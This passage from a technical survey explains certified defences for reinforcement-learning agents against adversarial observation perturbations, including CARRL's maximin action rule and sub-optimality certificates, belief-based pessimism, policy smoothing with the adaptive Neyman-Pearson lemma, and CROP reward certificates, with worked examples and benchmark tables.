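The guarantees require the agent's ε, written ε_rob, to be at least as large as the attacker's limit, ε_adv. Many sensors' errors have no strict limit. For Gaussian errors, Everett and colleagues suggest setting ε_rob to two standard deviations, which covers about 95% of the readings of one input. Over 200 independent readings, however, the chance that every error stays within that range is only about 0.01%. Raising that chance to 95% would require an ε_rob of about 3.7 standard deviations.

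### Three claims about the chosen action

Everett and colleagues make three claims about the rule. First, the exact rule avoids a bad action whenever a safer one exists. If action a′ is worth q or less at some state in the set, and another action is worth more than q at every state in the set, the rule does not pick a′. An ordinary deep Q-network may pick a′, because it evaluates actions only at the observed state.

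The second claim is that CARRL picks the same action as the exact rule if Q_l and Q_L rank the actions in the same order. Exact bounds meet this condition, and the bounds are exact when each ReLU stays active or stays inactive throughout the set.

Loose bounds can lead to a poor choice. Suppose the robot could only go straight or reverse, and reversing were worth −0.5 at every distance. Going straight is never worth less than −0.2, so it would always be better. But CARRL would reverse, because −0.5 is higher than the loose bound of −0.68 for going straight. Interval arithmetic would prevent this mistake, since it gives the exact minimum of −0.2.

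The third claim is the sub-optimality certificate. Let a** be the best action at the true state and a_C the action that CARRL takes. Then

0 ≤ Q(s₀, a**) − Q(s₀, a_C) ≤ max over a of Q_u(s_adv, a) − Q_l(s_adv, a_C)

where Q_u is an upper bound that bound propagation computes in the same way as Q_l. The left inequality holds because a** is the best action at s₀. For the right one, s₀ lies in the ball around s_adv, so Q(s₀, a**) cannot exceed the largest Q_u, and Q(s₀, a_C) cannot be below Q_l(s_adv, a_C). Subtracting the second limit from the first gives the certificate, which the agent can compute without knowing either s₀ or a**.

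In the example, going straight has the largest upper bound, 2.2, and the detour's lower bound is 0.45, so the certificate is 2.2 − 0.45 = 1.75. The true worst loss is 1.65, which occurs at a distance of 1.5, where going straight is worth 2.2 and the detour 0.55. The certificate is larger because it subtracts the detour's worst case, at a distance of 0.5, from the best case for going straight, at a distance of 1.5. Bounding the difference between the two Q-values directly would give exactly 1.65.

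Combining cases in this way can make the certificate large even when the best action is certain. Suppose s can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and one action is worth s while another is worth s − 0.1. Choosing the first action never loses anything, but the certificate is still 1.

The rule also doesn't minimize the true worst-case regret, the most an action can lose compared with the better one. Going straight loses at most 0.65, at a distance of 0.5, where the detour is worth 0.45 and going straight is worth −0.2. The detour can lose more than that, so a rule that minimized worst-case regret would go straight. CARRL takes the detour because its worst outcome is better, however much the agent gives up in other cases. That is sensible if −0.2 represents a crash, but less so if it represents a short delay.

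### "Certified" and "verified"

An action certificate and a sub-optimality certificate guarantee different things, and Everett and colleagues use separate words for them. They call a network "verified robust" at an input if no perturbation in the set can change its decision, and they call an algorithm "certified" if it produces a bound on the quality of its solution. The term "certified" comes from optimization, where a solver can often prove that its answer is within some distance of the best one without knowing the best one.

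CARRL is certified in this second sense. A perturbation may well change its action, and the certificate limits how much worse that action can be than the best one. More computing time would tighten the bounds, but the agent still would not know the true state, so it could not guarantee choosing the best action for it.

### Variants for sensitivity and for policy networks

Everett and colleagues also propose a rule for designers who want actions whose value depends little on the observation error. It scores each action by

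Q_L − λ(Q_U − Q_L)

where Q_U is the action's highest value over the set and λ sets the penalty for a wide range. With λ = 0, this is the original rule. Suppose the robot could also stop, and stopping were worth 0.3 at every distance. The detour's score is 0.45 − 0.1λ, so the robot would stop for any λ above 1.5, even though the detour is better at every distance. As λ grows, the rule ignores performance entirely and would prefer an action that is certain to be bad over one whose value is good but varies.

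Some agents have a policy network instead of a Q-network. For discrete actions, the network outputs a score for each action, called a logit, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. CARRL can bound the logits the same way it bounds Q-values, then either take the action with the highest lower bound or apply softmax to the lower bounds and sample from the resulting probabilities.

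The guarantee means less here because a logit does not measure reward. Adding the same number to every logit at a state leaves the policy unchanged but can change CARRL's choice. Suppose one action has a logit of 0 and another has a logit of s, where s can range from −0.5 to 1. The worst cases are 0 and −0.5, so CARRL takes the first action. Subtracting s from both gives logits of −s and 0, which describe the same policy. The worst cases are now −1 and 0, so CARRL takes the second action.

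### Cartpole and pedestrian avoidance

In cartpole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole and earns a reward of 1 per step, up to 200. Everett and colleagues trained a small network on clean observations, then attacked all four of its inputs: the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The attack uses the network's gradient to push the agent toward the action with the lowest Q-value at the true state. With ε_adv = 0.075, the unprotected agent's average reward fell from 200 to 105. CARRL with ε_rob = 0.1 restored it to 200. The standard simulator measures the angle in radians, so the attack could misreport it by about 4.3 degrees. An episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees.

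CARRL also helped against random noise. In the original experiment by Lütjens and colleagues, uniform noise of up to 0.25 on every input lowered the reward from 199 to 141, and CARRL with ε = 0.05 raised it to 180.

The attack was designed for an agent that, unlike CARRL, assumes its observation is correct. CARRL's bounds on the Q-values hold for any attack within ε_rob, but an attack designed against CARRL could reduce the reward further.

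The second task was to steer a simulated vehicle past a pedestrian who walked straight to their own goal without making way. The vehicle moved at 1 m/s and chose among 11 heading changes of up to 30 degrees in either direction. It received a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and −0.25 for a collision. Everett and colleagues perturbed only the pedestrian's observed position and ran 100 trials with each of five random seeds. Collisions became less frequent as ε_rob increased. Reward also rose until ε_rob reached about 0.1 meters, and the gain was greatest under the strongest perturbations.

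A simpler defense is to exaggerate the pedestrian's size in the network's input. In the situations Everett and colleagues examined, this produced lower Q-values than CARRL's bounds, so it was even more cautious. The Q-values reflect how the pedestrian moves as well as where they might be.

### The agent that runs away

With a large ε_rob, the vehicle stops heading toward its goal. In the later experiments, reward dropped sharply when ε_rob exceeded about 0.2 meters, and at 2.0 meters the vehicle drove away from the pedestrian even when its observations were accurate.

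Lütjens and colleagues give two explanations. First, a large ball contains states far from the training data, where the Q-values may be wrong. Second, even with perfect Q-values, every action might lead to a collision somewhere in the ball, and the agent would then stop or flee, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Loose bounds also make the agent more cautious. For one action in a large ball, the lowest Q-value among sampled states was 0.3, while the certified bound was 0.16.

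Under this reward scheme, the maximin rule can lower the agent's average reward. If every attempt ended in either the goal or a collision, trying for the goal would earn more on average than running away whenever the chance of success exceeded 20%. The maximin rule doesn't take that chance into account. If a collision is possible anywhere in the set, the agent runs away and earns nothing.

### Pong, hostile pedestrians and tighter bounds

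In Pong, Everett and colleagues let the adversary move the ball down by up to seven pixels to make the agent place its paddle too low. The defended agent tries every possible correction, moving the ball up by 0 to ε_rob pixels, and runs the network on each image. For a seven-pixel shift, this gives the exact worst case in at most eight runs. Over 50 games per setting, the reward was highest when ε_rob was about equal to ε_adv.

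This experiment shows that the decision rule works with a large image network, but it doesn't test the linear bounds, because CARRL did not use them. It also assumes that the agent knows the form of the attack, including that the ball always moves down. If the adversary could change every pixel independently, there would be far too many images to try.

Another test gave the vehicle accurate observations but made the pedestrian hostile. Once per second, the pedestrian chose at random whether to aim for the vehicle's predicted position, with a higher probability of doing so at higher levels of hostility. CARRL treated the pedestrian's position as uncertain, so the vehicle kept a greater distance and collided less often. Some positive ε_rob gave the best reward at every level of hostility, though the gains were smaller than under observation attacks. The certificate does not cover this threat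 because the pedestrian's behavior changes how the environment responds, not what the vehicle observes.

Everett and colleagues also replaced CARRL's bounds with tighter ones from a linear program. In 60 episodes of pedestrian avoidance, the two versions chose the same action at more than 99% of steps when ε_rob was below 0.1, but they disagreed more often at larger values. The looser bounds acted much like a slightly larger ε_rob, helping a little when ε_rob was too small for the attack and hurting a little when it was too large.

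On a desktop processor, CARRL took 0.68 milliseconds to choose an action in cartpole, compared with 0.24 for the ordinary network. In pedestrian avoidance, it took 1.85 milliseconds, compared with 0.30. CARRL's times are short enough for a robot, but the networks were small, with at most two layers of 64 units.

### An independent comparison

Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, tested CARRL on two Atari games and two driving simulations. The table gives average scores with and without a 10-step gradient-based attack.

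| Task | Undefended, no attack | CARRL, no attack | Undefended, attacked | CARRL, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 13.0 | −19.0 | 6.0 |
| Freeway | 29.0 | 18.5 | 2.0 | 15.4 |
| Merging | 14.9 | 12.6 | 10.4 | 12.0 |
| Highway driving | 24.8 | 24.4 | 15.2 | 12.4 |

CARRL protected the agent in the first three tasks, but it lost more than a third of the normal score in Pong and Freeway. In highway driving, it scored slightly lower than the undefended agent under the first attack, and 4.9 against 13.6 under the second. These differences are uncertain because the undefended agent's scores varied greatly, with standard deviations of 16 and 20 under the two attacks. Belaire and colleagues used policy networks for the driving tasks, where bounds on logits mean less, and this may have contributed to CARRL's low scores.

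### What if the Q-values are wrong?

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, object that CARRL's guarantee concerns only the Q-value the network estimates at each step. It does not bound the reward the agent collects. If the network overestimates the value of a dangerous action, the certificate contains the same error.

Everett and colleagues assume in their analysis that training has produced the optimal Q-function, Q*, and they acknowledge that real networks do not reach it exactly. Their reply is to suppose that the network's error is at most α everywhere. Every lower bound then falls by α, and every upper bound rises by α. The certificate becomes

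(max over a of Q_u(s_adv, a) + α) − (Q_l(s_adv, a_C) − α)

which is 2α wider than before. The choice of action stays the same, because subtracting α from every lower bound does not change which one is highest. With α = 0.1, the robot would still take the detour, and its certificate would grow from 1.75 to 1.95.

This reply is correct, but nobody has a reliable way to find α for a trained network. Errors are also unlikely to be equally large for all actions. Suppose the error could reach 0.1 for going straight but 1.5 for the detour, because the robot had rarely taken detours in training. The lower bounds would then be −0.78 for going straight and −1.05 for the detour, so the robot should go straight.

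A second objection is that Q* measures expected return when future observations are accurate. Suppose a narrow bridge and a wide road have the same Q-value because an agent that sees clearly can use either safely. The bridge is more dangerous under attack, but its Q-value does not reflect this.

The certificates from successive steps can still be combined, provided that the network has learned Q*. Let V* be the value of the best action at each state. Since Q*(s_t, a_t) is the expected value of r_t + γV*(s_{t+1}), the losses at successive steps add up to the loss over the whole episode:

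V*(s₀) − expected return = expected sum over t of γᵗ [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)]

This holds for any sequence of actions, including actions chosen under attack, and each bracketed term is at most the certificate at that step. If every certificate is at most c, the total loss is at most c/(1 − γ). At a discount of 0.99, a certificate of 1.75 at every step guarantees only that the total loss is at most 175. Network errors also accumulate and can add as much as 200α. The result is useful only if most certificates are small, and the certificate is often much larger than the true loss.

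### Narrowing the set with past observations

CARRL uses only the current observation to choose an action. An agent that remembers earlier observations and actions can often rule out some of the states in the ball. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that a policy network with memory can be more robust under attack. Sun and Zheng (2024) combined memory with the maximin rule in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*.

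The agent maintains a belief, the set of true states consistent with everything it has observed and done. The belief starts as the ball around the first observation. After each action, the agent replaces the belief with all the states it could have reached from any state in it, then keeps only those in the ball around the new observation. It then takes the action with the best worst case over the remaining states.

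Suppose the robot's first step on the detour brings it 0.3 closer to the obstacle. Its distance was between 0.5 and 1.5, so it is now between 0.2 and 1.2. If the sensor next reads 1.1, that reading alone allows distances from 0.6 to 1.6. The true distance must lie in both ranges, so it is between 0.6 and 1.2. The detour is still the maximin choice, but the certificate is 0.84, whereas using the second reading alone would give 2.04.

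The belief shrinks only if the sensor's errors vary. If the second reading had been 0.7, it would have allowed exactly the distances from 0.2 to 1.2, and the robot would have learned nothing. An adversary can keep the belief from shrinking by shifting every reading by the same amount. An accurate sensor has the same effect, since its error is always zero. So when the motion is this simple, the agent can remain uncertain even without an attack.

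Computing the exact belief is impractical in large environments, so Sun and Zheng trained a recurrent network to predict a set of possible states from past observations and actions. They combined these predictions with the maximin rule and tested the agent in a continuous grid world, where it has to find gold and avoid a bomb. Under a gradient-based attack with ε = 0.5, the agent earned 176 on average. It earned 46 when it used the predicted state without the maximin rule, and −71 when it applied the maximin rule over the whole ball without a belief. The averages cover only ten episodes each, but they suggest that the worst case over the whole ball can be too pessimistic to be useful.

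For Atari games, the method instead used a diffusion model, a network that removes noise from images, to generate possible clean frames. This approach relies on the fact that most pixel perturbations produce frames that could never occur in the game. In Pong, with pixel changes of up to 15/255, the full method scored 19.3 and the diffusion model alone scored 18.8, so the maximin rule added little. Without an attack, the full method scored 19.9 instead of the usual 21.

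Neither version provides a certificate like CARRL's, because nothing guarantees that the generated set contains the true state.

### Pessimism during training

Sun and Zheng also used the maximin rule while training the Q-network, so that the agent would learn from the same kind of decisions that it makes later. They bound how much this pessimism can cost when the agent considers the whole ball. Suppose that moving the state by a distance d changes any reward by at most l_r·d and any transition probability by at most l_p·d. In the long run, the Q-values under the simulated attack are then below the attack-free optimum by at most

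(1 + γ)/(1 − γ)² · Δ, where Δ = 2εγ(l_r + l_p |S| Rmax/(1 − γ))

Here |S| is the number of states. The factor of 2ε arises because the observation can be ε away from the true state, and the worst state the agent considers can be another ε away from the observation.

At a discount of 0.99, the factor in front of Δ is 19,900. If rewards lie between 0 and Rmax, no loss can exceed 100 Rmax, so the theorem gives an informative bound only when Δ is below about 0.5% of Rmax. The theorem shows which properties of the environment increase the loss from pessimism, but it won't give a useful bound for most tasks.

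Training with this rule may not converge. Ordinary Q-learning converges under standard conditions because each update brings any two sets of Q-values closer together. Sun and Zheng give a three-state example in which the pessimistic update can move them apart. The two sets differ by at most 10 before the update, but they lead the agent to choose different actions, which are worth 11 and 0 at the true next state. After the update, they differ by 11γ, which exceeds 10 if the discount factor γ is above 10/11.

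Their deep network avoids this problem by learning from the worst-case values themselves. In the example, those values are 3 and −1, which are closer together than before. However, this update treats the next state as if it were the worst candidate, so the pessimism can build up over many steps.

### Does the robustness come from training or from the decision rule?

Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, separated pessimism in choosing actions from pessimism in updating Q-values. They trained some agents with pessimistic updates and had others collect data under attack with the maximin rule but learn ordinary Q-values. They tested each agent with both the maximin rule and the greedy rule, which takes the action with the highest Q-value at the observed state.

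The main test was a five-by-five grid with gold worth 10, a bomb worth −10 and a penalty of 1 per step. The attacker could report the agent's position as any cell next to the true one, and episodes ended after 1,000 steps. The table shows average returns over 500 random seeds. The last column averages each seed's lowest return across 21 trained attackers and the case with no attacker.

| Q-values | Rule when tested | No attacker | Worst case |
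|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Greedy | 7 | −969 |
| Pessimistic updates | Greedy | −15 | −976 |
| Pessimistic updates | Maximin | −687 | −744 |
| Ordinary updates, data under attack | Greedy | 7 | −950 |
| Ordinary updates, data under attack | Maximin | −732 | −848 |

Most of the improvement in the worst case came from the decision rule. With pessimistic Q-values, the maximin rule did better than the greedy rule for 89.6% of seeds. Pessimistic updates gave a smaller additional gain. This supports CARRL's design, which adds the maximin rule to an ordinary Q-network.

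The improvement is modest, however, because a return near −1,000 means the agent wandered until time ran out. The maximin agents also did very badly with no attacker, and about 70% of their episodes reached the step limit. For the agent with pessimistic updates, the case without an attacker was the sole worst of the 22 cases for 268 of the 500 seeds. Venkatesh and colleagues attribute this to beliefs that rarely narrowed to a single cell. On average, 3.6 cells remained possible without an attacker and 2.5 under attack, which is expected if only varying errors reveal the true position. A one-cell error is also large on such a small grid.

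Attackers that could see the agent's belief did much more damage. The agent with pessimistic updates and the maximin rule averaged −159 against attackers that saw only the true cell, and −435 against attackers that could also see its belief. Evaluations that use only standard attacks, including CARRL's, may therefore overstate how well the maximin rule protects an agent.

The results were better in two larger environments. In a continuous version of the grid, with each attack tailored to the agent's decision rule, the agent with a belief averaged 2.0 and an ordinary agent averaged −20.8. An agent that used the whole ball averaged −26.0, which agrees with the earlier evidence that the ball alone is too pessimistic. Without an attacker, the agent with a belief lost little, averaging 3.7 instead of 4.1.

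In a version of cartpole with a maximum score of 500, Venkatesh and colleagues added the maximin rule to an ordinary network without retraining it. With ε = 0.05, the agent scored 500 under both random noise and a random-search attack, while the greedy rule scored about 291 under the noise and 300 under the attack. With perturbations of 0.1 on the pole's sensors, the maximin agent's worst average score dropped to 140, compared with 11 for the greedy agent. A maximin decision took 2.3 to 34 times as long as a greedy one, depending on the environment.

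In both environments, the belief is a box that provably contains the true state, computed from an exact model of the dynamics. The agent checks only 9 or 16 points in the box, so it can miss the worst state and has no guaranteed lower bound. CARRL's formula would provide that bound, since it already accepts a different limit for each input. An agent that applied the formula to the box would have a smaller set of possible states and a certificate, but it would need an accurate model of its environment.

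Venkatesh and colleagues suggest using the maximin rule only when the belief set is still large or the top actions have similar Q-values, and otherwise acting greedily. This would make the agent less cautious and reduce computing time. But a clear lead at the observed state does not prove that the action is best at the true state, so a bound over the whole set would be a safer test.

### Weighing the possible states

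Another way to reduce excessive caution is to weight each state by its probability. In the robot example, suppose the distance is either 0.5 or 1.5. Going straight has the higher average value unless the probability of the shorter distance is above about 72%. Under the maximin rule, the robot takes the detour however small that probability is.

Belaire and colleagues estimate a high weight for a state if showing the current observation there would change the agent's action almost as much as the strongest available attack, and a low weight if a different observation would have let the attacker do much more damage. During training, the agent maximizes its ordinary reward while reducing the difference between the reward expected at the observed state and the weighted average over the possible true states. The trained agent does not need to search when it chooses an action.

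In the same tests as CARRL, this agent scored 21.0 in Pong both with and without the gradient-based attack. In highway driving it scored 23.8 without the attack and 22.6 with it. These scores are much better than CARRL's, but the agent has no certificate. The weights depend on a guess about how the attacker behaves, and an attacker who behaves differently may exploit a state that the agent considered unlikely.

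Training agents to be moderately risk-averse can also improve their guarantees. In experiments by Li and colleagues, some risk aversion raised the certified lower bounds on utility, but too much made the policies overly conservative and lowered the bounds.

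## Guaranteeing the reward of a whole episode

Certificates for single decisions rarely combine into a useful guarantee for an episode. Users usually care about the total reward, so Kumar and colleagues certify it directly and allow individual actions to change. In Pong, such a guarantee can hold even if an attack moves the paddle the wrong way while the ball is at the far end of the screen.

### Policy smoothing

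Policy smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each observation before passing it to the policy. The agent uses only one noisy copy per step, so the method adds almost no computation when the agent acts. By comparison, the smoothed Q-function used for the certified radii in the Pong and Freeway tests averages Q-values over 10,000 copies. Policy smoothing also works with continuous actions.

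The adversary adds a perturbation ε_t to the observation at each step t, subject to one limit for the whole episode:

√(‖ε₁‖² + ‖ε₂‖² + … + ‖ε_T‖²) ≤ B

The attacker can use most of this budget on the few steps that matter most. It can also choose each perturbation after seeing everything that has happened so far, including the noise from earlier steps. It cannot see the noise that the agent is about to add, so the guarantee would fail if the agent's random number generator were predictable.

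Let p be the probability that the smoothed agent reaches a chosen return when it is not under attack. The certificate has to bound how far an attack can lower p.

### Why the proof for classifiers fails

If the adversary had to fix all its perturbations before the episode, the proof for classifiers would carry over. One could join the noise from all the steps into one long vector, which has a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction. The attack would shift the center of this distribution by at most B, as it does for a single image.

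An adversary that adapts can change the shape of the noise distribution as well as its center. The agent's actions reveal information about the noise the agent added, and the adversary can use this to choose its next perturbation. Suppose an episode has two steps, each observation is a single number, and σ = 1. The adversary leaves the first observation alone, then raises the second by 2 if the first noise value was positive and lowers it by 2 if it was negative. The total changes to the second observation, noise plus perturbation, cluster around 2 and −2. Shifting a single Gaussian cannot produce this distribution, so the classifier proof does not apply.

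### The adaptive Neyman-Pearson lemma

The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on statistical tests, identifies the worst case for any two distributions. Among all sets of episodes with probability p without the attack, the set with the lowest probability under attack contains the episodes with the smallest ratio of attacked to clean probability. An adaptive adversary can give this set a very complicated shape, but Kumar and colleagues proved that its probability under attack has a simple lower bound.

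They first remove any randomness from the adversary's choices. If the adversary picks a perturbation at random, its expected damage is an average over the possible picks, so at least one pick does at least that much damage. A deterministic adversary that always makes the most harmful pick is therefore at least as strong.

The next step is to compare the probability of an episode with and without the attack. The policy and the environment respond to a given noisy observation in the same way in both cases, so their probabilities cancel. Only the Gaussian densities remain, and the ratio is

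exp( Σ_t (2η_t·ε_t − ‖ε_t‖²) / 2σ² )

where η_t is the total change to the observation at step t, including both noise and perturbation.

We can assume that the adversary uses its whole budget, since this never weakens the worst case. The squared lengths ‖ε_t‖² then always add up to B², so the ratio depends only on the sum of the terms η_t·ε_t. Without the attack, each term is normally distributed with variance σ²‖ε_t‖², given what happened earlier. These variances always add up to σ²B², so the sum is also normal and has the same distribution even if the adversary adapts how it divides its budget during the episode.

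Kumar and colleagues prove this by working backward through the episode. They merge the last two perturbations into one of the same combined length, which leaves the relevant probabilities unchanged, and repeat until the whole budget falls on the first number of the first observation. That attack shifts a Gaussian by B, so the formula for classifiers applies again:

P(the agent reaches the return under attack) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

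With p = 0.95 and B = σ, the guaranteed probability is Φ(1.645 − 1), or 0.74.

The lemma shows that no attack in any environment can lower the probability further than a first-step attack does in the least favorable environment. The proof doesn't imply that a real adversary should attack at the first step. In Pong, for example, it would do better to wait until the ball approaches the paddle.

The bound is tight because an adversary can attain it in some environments. One example is a one-step game in which the agent takes the good action if the first number in its noisy observation is below a threshold, chosen so that this happens with probability p. An adversary that raises the number by B lowers the probability to exactly Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ). A better guarantee therefore requires more information about the policy or the environment than p alone.

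### From probabilities to an average return

For a game that the agent either wins or loses, the formula bounds the chance of winning. For a game with a score, one can apply it to the chance of reaching each possible score and add up the results. Suppose an agent's return is 0, 10 or 20. Without an attack, it earns at least 10 with probability 0.95 and 20 with probability 0.70, so its average return is 10 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.70 = 16.5. Under an attack with B = 0.5σ, the two probabilities are at least 0.874 and 0.510, so the average return is at least 13.8.

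The clean probabilities have to be estimated from simulated episodes. For general scores, Kumar and colleagues use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the error of all the estimates at once. With 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, they lower each estimate by about 1.2 percentage points. In cartpole, the agent earns 1 for each step the pole stays up, so they could instead use a binomial limit for each of the 200 steps, which gave slightly better certificates.

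### Results in four environments

Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on four tasks and played 10,000 episodes to compute each certificate.

| Task | Length | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Up to 200 steps | 1 per step |
| Pong, one round | About 100 steps | 1 for winning the point, otherwise 0 |
| Freeway, hard mode | 250 steps | Game score |
| Mountain Car | Up to 999 steps | 1 for reaching the goal, otherwise 0 |

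The smoothed agents were also trained with noise. Most of the agents based each decision on several recent observations. The adversary could perturb each observation only when it first arrived, and the perturbation then stayed in the agent's memory.

For comparison, they attacked ordinary agents with a method that saves its budget for important moments, perturbing an observation only if doing so can make the agent choose an action whose Q-value is lower than the best one by a set amount. In Pong and cartpole, the smoothed agents' guaranteed performance was higher than the ordinary agents' measured performance under this attack. This is strong evidence that the certificates are useful on these tasks, because a guarantee covers every possible attack, while the ordinary agents faced only one kind.

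The advantage depends on how fragile the ordinary agent is. The main cartpole agent used five observations at a time, which gave its network 20 inputs. An ordinary agent that used only the latest observation, with four inputs, was much less vulnerable. The certified reward was still higher than the reward this agent earned under large perturbations.

An attack on the smoothed agents did far less damage than the certificates allow. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the certificates were loose or the attack was weak. Smoothed agents are hard to attack because each action depends on one noise sample that the adversary cannot see, so a perturbation that makes a bad action look best on average may still fail for that sample.

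### How the guarantee depends on the horizon

The formula contains the total budget but not the number of steps, so the horizon doesn't affect the bound if the adversary has a fixed budget for the whole episode. But an adversary that can tamper with a sensor can usually do so at every step. If each perturbation can have length ε, the total budget over T steps is ε√T.

Suppose p = 0.95, σ = 0.2 and the adversary can add a perturbation of length 0.02 at each step.

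| Steps | Total budget B | B/σ | Guaranteed probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.74 |
| 400 | 0.40 | 2.0 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 3.2 | 0.06 |

To keep the guarantee at 0.74 for 400 steps, the noise would have to double to 0.4 and the agent would still have to succeed 95% of the time with that noise, but a longer episode doesn't make an agent more tolerant of noise.

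Kumar and colleagues had this problem when they extended Pong from one round to a full game, which ends when a player has scored 21 points. The certificate for the full game no longer exceeded the performance of the ordinary agent under attack. Their explanation is that the certificate must hold even in the least favorable environment, where one perturbation can ruin all future rewards. In Pong, one perturbation can cost only a few points, because little carries over to a new round except the positions of the paddles and the momentum of the ball. To lower the average score, an adversary needs a budget that grows with the square root of the number of rounds, while the noise stays the same.

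Sampling error may matter even more. Suppose a game consisted of 21 unrelated rounds, the smoothed agent won each with probability 0.95, and the adversary could use 0.5σ in each round. The total budget would be 0.5σ√21, or about 2.29σ. The last row of the table assumes that the win rates in the simulated episodes match the true probabilities.

| Method | Guaranteed average number of wins |
|---|---|
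| Certify each round separately | 18.4 |
| Certify the whole game, with exact probabilities | 17.1 |
| Certify the whole game, from 10,000 episodes | 8.7 |

Certifying the game as a whole weakens the guarantee only slightly if the probabilities are exact. With 10,000 episodes, however, the margin from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality means that the highest clean probability that can be certified is 98.8%, even for winning at least one round. A budget of 2.29σ reduces 98.8% to 48%. Kumar and colleagues used this inequality for full Pong, so more episodes or tighter statistical bounds might have recovered part of the guarantee.

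### A bound on the median return

Wu and colleagues developed two reward certificates. The simpler one, CROP-GRE, uses the same random policy as policy smoothing but limits the perturbation at each step to ε, so the total perturbation over H steps is at most ε√H.

Their first bound concerns the average return. Smoothing limits how fast the average can change as the perturbation grows, so an attack can lower it by at most

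√(2/π) · (Jmax − Jmin) · ε√H/σ

where Jmin and Jmax are the lowest and highest possible returns. With ε = 0.02 and σ = 0.2, this is 80% of the whole range at 100 steps and more than the whole range after 157. Wu and colleagues consider this bound too loose for practical use.

They get much better results by bounding a percentile, such as the median. The p-th percentile of the return under attack is at least as high as the p′-th percentile without an attack, where

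p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ)

For the median, p is 0.5. At 100 steps, p′ is 0.159, so the median return under attack is at least the 15.9th percentile of the clean returns. To estimate this bound, one plays 10,000 noisy episodes, sorts their returns and takes a value slightly below the required percentile to allow for sampling error. That value is about the 1,527th lowest return at 100 steps and about the 203rd lowest at 400 steps.

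If p′ falls below about 0.0003, even the lowest of 10,000 returns is not a safe bound at 95% confidence. For the median, this happens when ε√H exceeds 3.43σ, which in the example is after about 1,180 steps. A bound on the median also does not limit how badly the agent does in the worse half of its episodes, so a vehicle could have a good median return and still crash in 40% of episodes.

Wu and colleagues note that their proof fixes the noise in advance and so does not cover an adaptive adversary. The adaptive Neyman-Pearson lemma extends the proof to this case. The policy is the same, and an adversary limited to ε at each step cannot exceed a total of ε√H, so the percentile bound also holds against adaptive adversaries.

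### Searching all the trajectories an attack could cause

The other certificate, CROP-LoRE, uses the environment's actual behavior. The agent acts on the smoothed Q-function, so each state has a certified radius. With more than two actions, analogous radii show which lower-ranked actions a perturbation of a given size might make the highest-ranked. The method simulates every trajectory these actions could produce, and the lowest return among them is the guarantee.

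Suppose an agent makes three decisions, each between two actions, in a game without randomness. Without an attack, it earns 1 at each step, for a return of 3. The certified radii at the three steps are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.20. The other actions have these effects:

- Changing the first action ends the game with no reward.
- Changing the second earns 0 at that step but leads to a state where the agent's preferred action earns 2. The certified radius there is 0.15, and the other action earns 0.
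- Changing only the third earns 0 at that step.

The search starts with no perturbation and raises the limit ε to the next radius at which a new action becomes possible.

| Limit per step | New trajectory | Its return | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | No action changes | 3 | 3 |
| 0.10 to 0.15 | Second action changes | 3 | 3 |
| 0.15 to 0.20 | Second action changes, then the agent fails to recover | 1 | 1 |
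| 0.20 to 0.30 | Third action changes | 2 | 1 |
| 0.30 or more | First action changes | 0 | 0 |

Action certificates would guarantee the full return only for perturbations below 0.10. The search extends this guarantee to 0.15, because the agent can still earn the full return if its second action changes.

If rewards are never negative, the search can stop following a trajectory once it has earned as much as the lowest return found so far, because the remaining steps cannot lower the guarantee. In the example, the agent has earned 2 before the third step of the original path, so with a limit of 0.25 the search need not simulate what follows. Wu and colleagues made this possible in one game by changing the score for a lost ball from negative to zero.

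The method requires a deterministic environment, because it simulates each action once and treats the result as the only possible one. In a random environment, the same action could also lead to states that the search never visits. The method also needs a simulator that can return to earlier states, and its guarantee covers only a single starting state.

These conditions are restrictive. Kumar and colleagues point out that in a deterministic Atari game, an agent could memorize a winning sequence of actions and ignore its observations, which would make every observation attack harmless. They used versions that randomly repeat the agent's previous action. CROP-LoRE is therefore more useful for measuring how robust a policy is than for guaranteeing its performance after deployment.

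Wu and colleagues found that over a wide range of perturbation sizes, the guaranteed return equaled the return under an actual attack, so the bound could not have been higher. In Freeway, they guaranteed that an agent trained with RadialRL would score at least 2 over 200 steps when perturbations to each frame had an ℓ2 norm of at most 1.2. In Pong, they could guarantee a score above zero only for small perturbations.

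The number of trajectories can grow exponentially with the horizon. Wu and colleagues stopped their searches after 200 steps in the Atari games and after 10 in cartpole and highway driving, but the searches still took from a few hours to five days. Statistical confidence also falls as the search tree grows. Wu and colleagues give it as (1 − α)ᴺ, where α is the error probability at each state and N is the number of states in the search at which an attack could change the action. With α = 0.05, the value they used, the confidence drops below one half when N reaches 14.

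### Bounding the average in one calculation

Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023), in *ReCePS*, return to policy smoothing but bound the average return without dividing it into thresholds. An attack changes the distribution of episodes from p to some other distribution q. They measure the difference with an f-divergence,

D(q‖p) = ∫ f(dq/dp) dp

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. They then look for the lowest average return over every q whose divergence from p is at most ε_D. This includes distributions that no adversary could produce, but it turns the search into a convex optimization problem, which standard software can solve.

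The problem reduces to a choice of two numbers, ν > 0 and η. For any such choice, the average return under attack is at least

ν ( η − E[ f*(η + ε_D − J/ν) ] )

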